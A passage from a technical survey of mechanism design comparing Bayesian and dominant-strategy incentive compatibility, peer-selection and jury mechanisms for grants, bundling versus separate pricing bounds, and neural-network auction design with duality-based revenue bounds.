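BIC allows more mechanisms than DIC, so there is also more to describe. If the agents' types are independent and each agent has m equally likely types, every BIC rule is a weighted combination of rules that pair each type of agent 1 with a type of agent 2 and choose agent 1 when the reports form a pair. With ten types per agent, there are 3,628,800 such pairings, whereas a DIC rule consists of a single probability.

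Correlation between the agents' types helps the seller in an auction, but it hurts the designer here. If the types match with probability 49% instead of 50%, agent 1 gains by misreporting her type, and the only BIC rules left are those that ignore the reports. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that no other rules are BIC whenever the matrix of type probabilities has full rank, which is the condition under which Cremer and McLean's seller can collect the full surplus.

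In the ring of seven commitments, requiring DIC lowers the designer's payoff by much more than the 2% in Yao's example. The best DIC mechanism earns 7/12, or about 0.583, while the best BIC rule earns 13/18, or about 0.722. A designer who could see the types would earn 0.75. At most profiles, the best BIC rule gives the good to the agent who is worth most. The exceptions are (2, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 1), where agent 1 wins with probability 1/3 although another agent is worth more. At (1, 1, 2), where agents 2 and 3 are worth the same, agent 2 wins with probability 1/3 and agent 3 otherwise. Each agent's average chance of winning is then the same for all its types: 1/3 for agent 1, 2/9 for agent 2 and 5/18 for agent 3.

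We can check that no BIC rule earns more by adding 1/3 to agent 2's value when her type is 1, subtracting 1/3 when it is 2, and doing the reverse for agent 3. Under any BIC rule, both types of each agent win equally often, so these changes cancel out. At each profile, a rule can earn at most the largest adjusted value, or zero if all are negative, and this maximum averages 13/18. Every BIC rule that earns this much must use a lottery, so relaxing DIC to BIC does not remove the need for lotteries.

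Outside information can serve the same purpose as a side bet. *Selecting a Winner with External Referees* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2023) studies agents who know something about their own suitability for a prize and a referee with no stake in the outcome, who sends a less accurate report on each of them. The best DIC rule that treats the agents alike ignores what they say about themselves and picks at random among those with the best referee reports. With n agents and a referee who is right with probability r, the winner is suitable with probability r − (2r − 1)/2ⁿ.

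Suppose there are two agents who know their own suitability, and r = 3/4. The best BIC rule also follows the referee, but uses the agents' own claims to break ties. Claiming to be suitable raises an agent's chance of being chosen by 1/2 if both referee reports are good and lowers it by 1/6 if both are bad. An unsuitable agent is three times as likely to get a bad report as a good one, so she gains nothing on average from lying. The rule raises the probability of choosing a suitable agent from 62.5% to about 65.6%.

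Bloch and colleagues find that when agents report on themselves, the largest possible gain from using BIC instead of DIC is slightly greater with three agents but negligible with ten or more. If the agents instead report on each other, BIC does no better than DIC with two agents. With three or more it can do better, but by less than when agents report on themselves.

### What dominant strategies protect against

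BIC mechanisms rely on agents having the beliefs the designer expects and on everyone else reporting honestly. Under DIC, an agent doesn't have to predict what the others will do and gains nothing by finding out. Under the BIC rule for the ring, if agent 1 is of type 3 and learns that agents 2 and 3 will both report type 2, she is certain to lose if she reports honestly and certain to win if she reports type 2. Under the DIC lottery, her chance of winning is 1/2 whatever she reports.

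Niemeyer and Preusser's designer doesn't need to know what the agents believe, because truthfulness under DIC does not depend on beliefs. With BIC, she would need to know what each applicant thinks the others know, which is hard to find out in a grant competition. When each agent's type is a single number, types are independent and payoffs are linear, a seller loses no revenue by requiring DIC instead of BIC.

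### Types between the grid points

To compute an optimal mechanism, researchers often replace a continuum of types with a finite grid. With BIC, the result is easy to extend to the types in between, because the mechanism can treat each one as the grid type whose report is best for it on average. With DIC, the best grid report can depend on what the others report, so this method no longer gives each agent a dominant strategy.

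Zuo describes a way around this when the designer can give agents nothing. An agent whose type lies off the grid gets her favourite option if everyone else is on the grid, and nothing otherwise. When types have several dimensions and the designer cannot withhold goods or tasks, for example because every job must go to someone, there may be no way to extend the mechanism beyond the grid. Lundy and Fu construct a two-agent rule that is DIC on a finite set of types but cannot be extended to a DIC rule that also covers all the types in between, even with lotteries. Dobzinski and colleagues had already shown that such extensions always exist when each type is a single number.

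Lundy and Fu also give an example in which the revenue computed for the finite set exceeds what the seller can earn from the full set by an unbounded factor. One reason is that a price acceptable to every type in the finite set may be too high for a type between them.

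## What can a designer use when the best mechanism cannot be written down?

A grant competition with 100 applicants, each with only two possible types, has more than 10³¹ possible commitments. No computer can solve a linear program of that size or write out the solution. The designer can still run a mechanism that is easy to state and, under some conditions, nearly optimal. Sellers of several goods have similar options, and in small problems they can also use a computer to search for a good mechanism.

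### Drawing a winner from the top ranks

Niemeyer and Preusser propose a "ranking-based mechanism" for the grant problem. The designer ranks the agents by peer value, breaking ties in a fixed order, and chooses a share p, such as the top 10%. She then takes three steps.

1. She draws one agent at random from the top share.
2. She works out where that agent would have ranked after every report the agent could have made.
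3. If all those ranks lie in the top share and the agent's peer value is not negative, the agent gets the good. Otherwise the designer keeps it.

Step 2 includes the check because agents can improve their rank by lowering their rivals' peer values. Without it, an agent in 11th place might get into the top ten by lying.

With n agents, and pn a whole number, each agent who passes the check wins with probability 1/(pn), and everyone else has no chance. The check already covers every report an agent could make, so whether she passes depends only on the other agents' reports, and the mechanism is DIC. It is also feasible. Every agent who passes is in the top share at the actual reports, so at most pn agents pass and their chances add up to at most 1.

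For the 100 applicants with two types each, the designer has to compute at most 20,000 peer values, all close to the profile of reports she received. She needs no plan for the other profiles, but she still needs a joint distribution of types and values.

### How far one report can move a rank

The mechanism does badly when many agents in the top share fail the check. Niemeyer and Preusser measure this risk by the informational size δ, which is the largest change, as a fraction of n, that any agent could make to her own rank by changing her report.

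Suppose there are 100 agents with non-negative peer values, p is 0.1, and no agent's report can move their own rank by more than two places. The agents in the first eight places then stay in the top ten whatever they report. At least eight agents pass, each with a 10% chance of winning, so the designer allocates the good with probability at least 0.8. With 1,000 agents and the same two-place limit, at least 98 of the top 100 pass, and the bound rises to 0.98. The general bound is ⌊n(p − δ)⌋/(np), where the brackets mean rounding down.

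A larger p makes the good less likely to go to waste, but it also makes agents with lower peer values eligible. If the 100 peer values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, drawing from the top ten guarantees a payoff of about 0.77, and drawing from the top 20 guarantees about 0.82, the best guarantee of this kind. With 1,000 agents evenly spaced in the same way, the designer can draw from a smaller share of them. Drawing from the top 63 guarantees about 0.94, and no DIC mechanism could earn more than 1.

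Theorem 6 of Niemeyer and Preusser turns this into a limit result. It considers a sequence of problems with more and more agents and makes two assumptions:

- The informational size tends to zero in probability, so profiles at which one report matters a lot may exist but become rare.
- The sequence is regular. For any margin ε, however small, there is a fixed share of the agents whose peer values are within ε of the highest, with probability tending to 1.

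Under these assumptions, the gap between the best ranking-based mechanism and the best DIC mechanism tends to zero. The proof compares both with a benchmark in which the designer always gets the highest peer value, or zero if all are negative. No DIC mechanism can beat this benchmark. With a small p and a much smaller δ, the ranking-based mechanism seldom wastes the good, and it gives the good to an agent almost as valuable as the best one. If regularity fails because one agent is far more valuable than the rest, the winner still comes from near the top, but the designer may miss that agent.

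Small informational size is plausible when each agent knows about only a few others. A researcher who can judge three neighbouring projects can move her own rank by at most three places. It is also plausible when everybody rates everybody. If 1,001 agents rate one another from 1 to 5 and the designer cares about average ratings, one report shifts each average by at most 0.004, though this can still change many ranks if the averages are close together. The theorem is of no use if one applicant's opinion decides how the designer sees everybody else.

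### Awarding several grants

Niemeyer and Preusser show that their mechanism also works with several identical goods, and they note that it resembles an earlier rule called Credible Subset. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) describes that rule for k grants when each applicant scores m others. The k top scorers are eligible, and so is anyone who would be among them if her own scores for others did not count. Each eligible applicant wins with probability k/(k + m), and the designer sometimes awards nothing to keep the probability at that level. With three reviews per applicant, this happens at most 23% of the time when there are ten grants, but it can happen 75% of the time when there is only one.

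Aziz and colleagues propose a rule that always awards all the grants. The designer divides the applicants into groups, and each applicant distributes one point among people outside her own group. Each group gets grants in proportion to its share of the points, with a lottery to settle fractions, and its top scorers win them. An applicant's report affects neither her group's total nor her place within it. In simulations, this rule picked high-quality applicants more often than earlier truthful rules did.

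### Juries with many agents

A designer loses little by choosing the jurors and candidates in advance if it does not matter who plays which role. Niemeyer and Preusser's Theorem 7 assumes that the agents' values to the designer are independent and that each agent receives a separate noisy signal about every other agent. Under these assumptions, the best jury mechanism becomes nearly optimal as the number of agents grows if all agents are equally good judges of any given candidate, or if all candidates are alike before anyone reports.

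The proof doubles the number of agents to 2n, and the designer makes half of them jurors and half candidates. The jurors then tell her as much about the n candidates as n agents could have told her about one another if lying had been impossible. When there are many agents, doubling their number adds hardly anything to the best result she could hope for, so the jury is close to the best possible.

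Small informational size alone does not guarantee that jury mechanisms perform close to the optimum. Niemeyer and Preusser build an example from independent groups of three. In each group, two members have peer value 1 and the third has 0, but which two varies. A single juror can pick a member worth 1 from the other two only two thirds of the time, and a designer who picks someone in advance does no better. Jurors from other groups know nothing useful. Every jury mechanism therefore yields at most 2/3, however many groups there are. The ranking-based mechanism with p = 2/3 yields 1, because it can use information from all three members of a group and still let any of them win.

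### Selling goods separately or in one bundle

A seller with several goods and one buyer can set a separate price for each good or one price for the whole bundle, but either method can earn far less than the other. Suppose the first of ten goods is worth 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, the second is worth 10,000 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise nothing, and so on. With separate prices, the seller earns 1 per good, or 10 in total. With a single price for all ten, the seller earns only about 1, because a buyer willing to pay it almost always wants just one of the goods. Bundling does better if each of m goods is worth at least t with probability 1/t, for every t above 1. The seller still earns 1 per good with separate prices, but the whole bundle is usually worth around m·ln m, and the seller can charge nearly that.

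Hart and Nisan began the systematic comparison of these methods with the best possible mechanism. In 2014 Moshe Babaioff, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Matthew Weinberg proved that if the buyer's values are additive and independent across goods, the better of the two methods earns at least a sixth of the maximum revenue, which is a factor of 6. This factor barely improved over the next decade, but several groups lowered it in 2026. Google researchers used a system of AI agents to reduce it from 5.2 to 3.52. Huang (2026), in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, reached 2.645, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn reached 2.5. Giannakopoulos and Hahn also found a case in which the factor is 2.19, so no general bound can be lower than that.

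| Method | Independent values, further assumption | Share of maximum revenue guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better of the two | None | 40% (no guarantee above 46% is possible) |
| Better of the two | Same distribution for every good | 46.5% |
| Separate prices, ten goods | None | 34% |
| Separate prices, two goods | Same distribution for both | 78.2%, exact |
| One bundle | Same distribution for every good | 40% |
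| One bundle | Every good's distribution is regular | 50%, exact |

For m goods sold separately, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows like the logarithm of m. Any bound for separate prices must grow at least logarithmically.

The 50% guarantee is new. *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (2025) had shown that one bundle suffices for regular goods, but its bounds combine to a factor of 18. Huang proves a factor of 2 with a different argument that needs no transport plan. Let S be the buyer's total value for all the goods, p her payment, and ℓ her value for the goods she does not get. Let w = p + ℓ, which equals S minus her surplus. If her value for one good rises by a small amount d, her surplus rises by at least d times her chance of getting that good, because she could still take her old offer. Since S rises by d, w rises by at most d times her chance of not getting the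 good. So w can differ between buyers only to the extent that goods go unsold.

For regular distributions, Huang proves that half the average difference in w between two independent buyers is at most E[ℓ]. The smaller of two independent draws of w averages E[w] minus half that average difference, so its average is at least E[w] − E[ℓ], which is the menu's revenue. Since w never exceeds a buyer's total value S, revenue is at most the average of the smaller of two independent buyers' total values.

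That average is what a second-price auction for the bundle earns from two such buyers. Each buyer faces a price set by the other's bid, and no price earns more per buyer than the best bundle price, so the auction earns at most twice what that price earns from one buyer. The argument also shows that a seller with one buyer can earn at least as much by finding a second and holding this auction as by learning the distribution and solving for the optimal menu. With two uniform goods, the optimal menu earns 0.549 from one buyer, and the auction earns 0.767 from two.

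Most of these guarantees disappear without independence. When values are independent, a seller facing several additive buyers can still get a constant share of the optimal revenue, as *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) recounts. She either sells the goods separately or holds a second-price auction for each good and charges every buyer an entry fee, whichever earns more. A buyer's fee may depend on the other buyers' reports but not on the buyer's own.

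### Shortening a menu

A 40% guarantee offers little reassurance to a seller who can describe her buyer's values precisely. She may prefer to shorten a good long menu. Rounding the menu's probabilities to a grid makes many offers identical, but even tiny changes can lead buyers to switch from expensive offers to cheap ones. She can prevent most of this by taking the same small percentage off every price. This discount saves buyers more money on expensive offers, so a buyer who switches will not move to a much cheaper one.

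For two goods with values of at most 1, using a discount of ε and a grid of width ε² loses at most 4ε in revenue. This proves that a finite menu is enough, but it doesn't establish that a few offers would do, since up to 100 million could remain at ε = 0.01.

Short menus can do much better than that, as a single price for the pair does in the Beta example. A lottery can matter more when there are few types. In one case Gonczarowski lists, the first good is worth 1 or 2 and the second is worth 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The best menu offers either both goods for 4, or the first good and a 50% chance of the second for 2.50. It earns 2.625 on average, compared with 2.50 for the best menu without a lottery.

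### Linear programs on a grid

A designer who wants more than a guarantee can restrict types to a grid and solve the linear program, but the program quickly becomes very large. With ten possible values per good, two buyers and two goods give 10,000 type profiles and about two million truth-telling inequalities. Adding a third buyer raises these to a million profiles and about 300 million inequalities. Liu and colleagues note that if all values come independently from the same distribution, the program stays manageable when any two of three numbers are fixed: the buyers, the goods and the possible values per good. Keeping it manageable relies on merging cases that differ only in the names of buyers or goods.

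The solution on a grid also only approximates the solution for a continuum of types. For one buyer with m goods worth between 0 and 1, Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that the maximum revenues in the two settings differ by at most 2m/√K − m/K when the grid has K steps. For two goods, this bound is 0.38 at 100 steps and 0.04 at 10,000, though the actual difference may be far smaller. With several agents, a grid mechanism may not extend to the types between grid points.

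Some problems without payments have enough structure that the designer doesn't need the linear program. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a planner who visits agents one at a time and shares out a limited stock, such as protective equipment for hospitals. Each agent privately knows how much she needs and dislikes getting more or less than that. A deterministic truthful rule is then equivalent to a list of available amounts, from which each agent gets the one she likes best. If the list has nothing between 0.2 and 0.6, and a unit of excess is as bad as a unit of shortage, agents who need between 0.2 and 0.4 get 0.2, and those who need between 0.4 and 0.6 get 0.6.

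The planner's gain from needs between two neighbouring amounts on the list does not depend on the other amounts. On a grid, she can therefore draw an arrow from each amount to every larger one, label it with that gain, and find the path with the largest total. With 100 amounts there are about 10³⁰ lists but only 4,950 arrows. As the grid gets finer, the result converges to the best deterministic rule. With two agents, if excess supplies do the first agent little enough harm, the planner can skip the search and give that agent what she asks for, up to a cap. The method works because only one agent reports at a time, so promises to different agents never conflict as they do in the grant problem.

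### Auctions designed by neural networks

When the table of a linear program grows too large, a neural network can replace it. The designer trains the network to raise revenue on values sampled from the distribution. The methods differ mainly in how they treat truthfulness.

RegretNet, from Paul Dütting and colleagues, turns all the bidders' reports directly into chances of winning and payments. Training penalises regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying. This makes regret small but not zero, so the auction is only approximately DIC. Measuring regret requires searching for the best lie, and a poor search makes an auction look more truthful than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) addresses this problem.

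GemNet, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is exactly dominant-strategy incentive compatible. For each bidder, a network takes the other bidders' reports and produces a menu of offers, and the bidder gets her favourite. Her report cannot change the menu, so she has no reason to lie. But two bidders' favourite offers can include the same good, so the designer has to solve a further optimisation problem after training to remove such conflicts.

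The revenue of any exactly DIC auction is a lower bound on the maximum revenue. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, train networks to find upper bounds, which limit how much more revenue might be possible. These bounds use flows between types, in which each type's probability flows to types it might imitate and eventually out of the system.

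A buyer values a single good at 3 with probability 1/2 and at 1 otherwise. One possible flow sends the high type's probability to the low type and then sends everything out. The high type contributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to the upper bound on revenue. The low type contributes its outflow times its own value, minus its inflow times the high value, which is 1 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −0.5. The seller avoids this loss by not selling to the low type, so the bound is 1.5, which equals the expected revenue from a price of 3. If both types' probabilities flow straight out instead, the bound is 2, which is valid but loose. Any flow that balances at every type gives a valid bound, so Jiang and colleagues build their network to produce only balanced flows, and training only has to search for a low bound.

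Their results for independent, additive values are the best evidence so far on how good learned auctions are.

| Setting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two bidders, two goods | Upper bound within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue |
| Three bidders, two goods | Upper bound within 3.7% of GemNet's revenue |
| One bidder, Manelli and Vincent's bundling example | Upper bound within 0.6% of the known maximum |
| Several bidders, two possible values per good, two goods | Yao's exact maximum recovered |

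GemNet's auctions thus earn at least about 98% and 96% of the maximum DIC revenue in the first two settings. RegretNet's revenue can exceed the upper bound on what any DIC auction could earn, so the figure depends on bidders being honest when they would do better to lie.

### From a computed optimum to a formula

With one buyer, numerical search has led to proofs. In *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks* (2019), Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo trained a network on several problems, including some whose best menus were unknown, and then proved that menus it found were optimal. Giannakopoulos and Hahn derived an exact constant, the 78.2% for two goods, by constructing a matching upper bound on a grid with any number of steps and then letting the steps shrink to zero. The constant measures how well separate prices do in the worst case and doesn't describe the best menu.

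Jiang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, for auctions with several bidders and several goods, closed forms existed only when each bidder had two possible values per good. Those formulas came from theoretical arguments rather than from a numerical optimum. Liu and colleagues have since extended them to any number of buyers and goods, provided that all values are drawn independently from the same two-point distribution. Their optimal dominant-strategy incentive-compatible auction is deterministic. With two buyers, two goods, and equally likely values of 1 or 2, each good costs 2, except that a buyer whose rival values both goods at 1 can buy the pair for 3. The expected revenue is 25/8, the maximum given by Yao's formula.

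The same paper shows how limited such formulas are. If the number of possible values can grow, finding the best mechanism is #P-hard, even for a single buyer whose values for the goods all have the same distribution. In the cases used to prove this, the best mechanism is just a single price for the whole bundle, and the seller knows it is one of two particular prices, but it is hard to compute which one.
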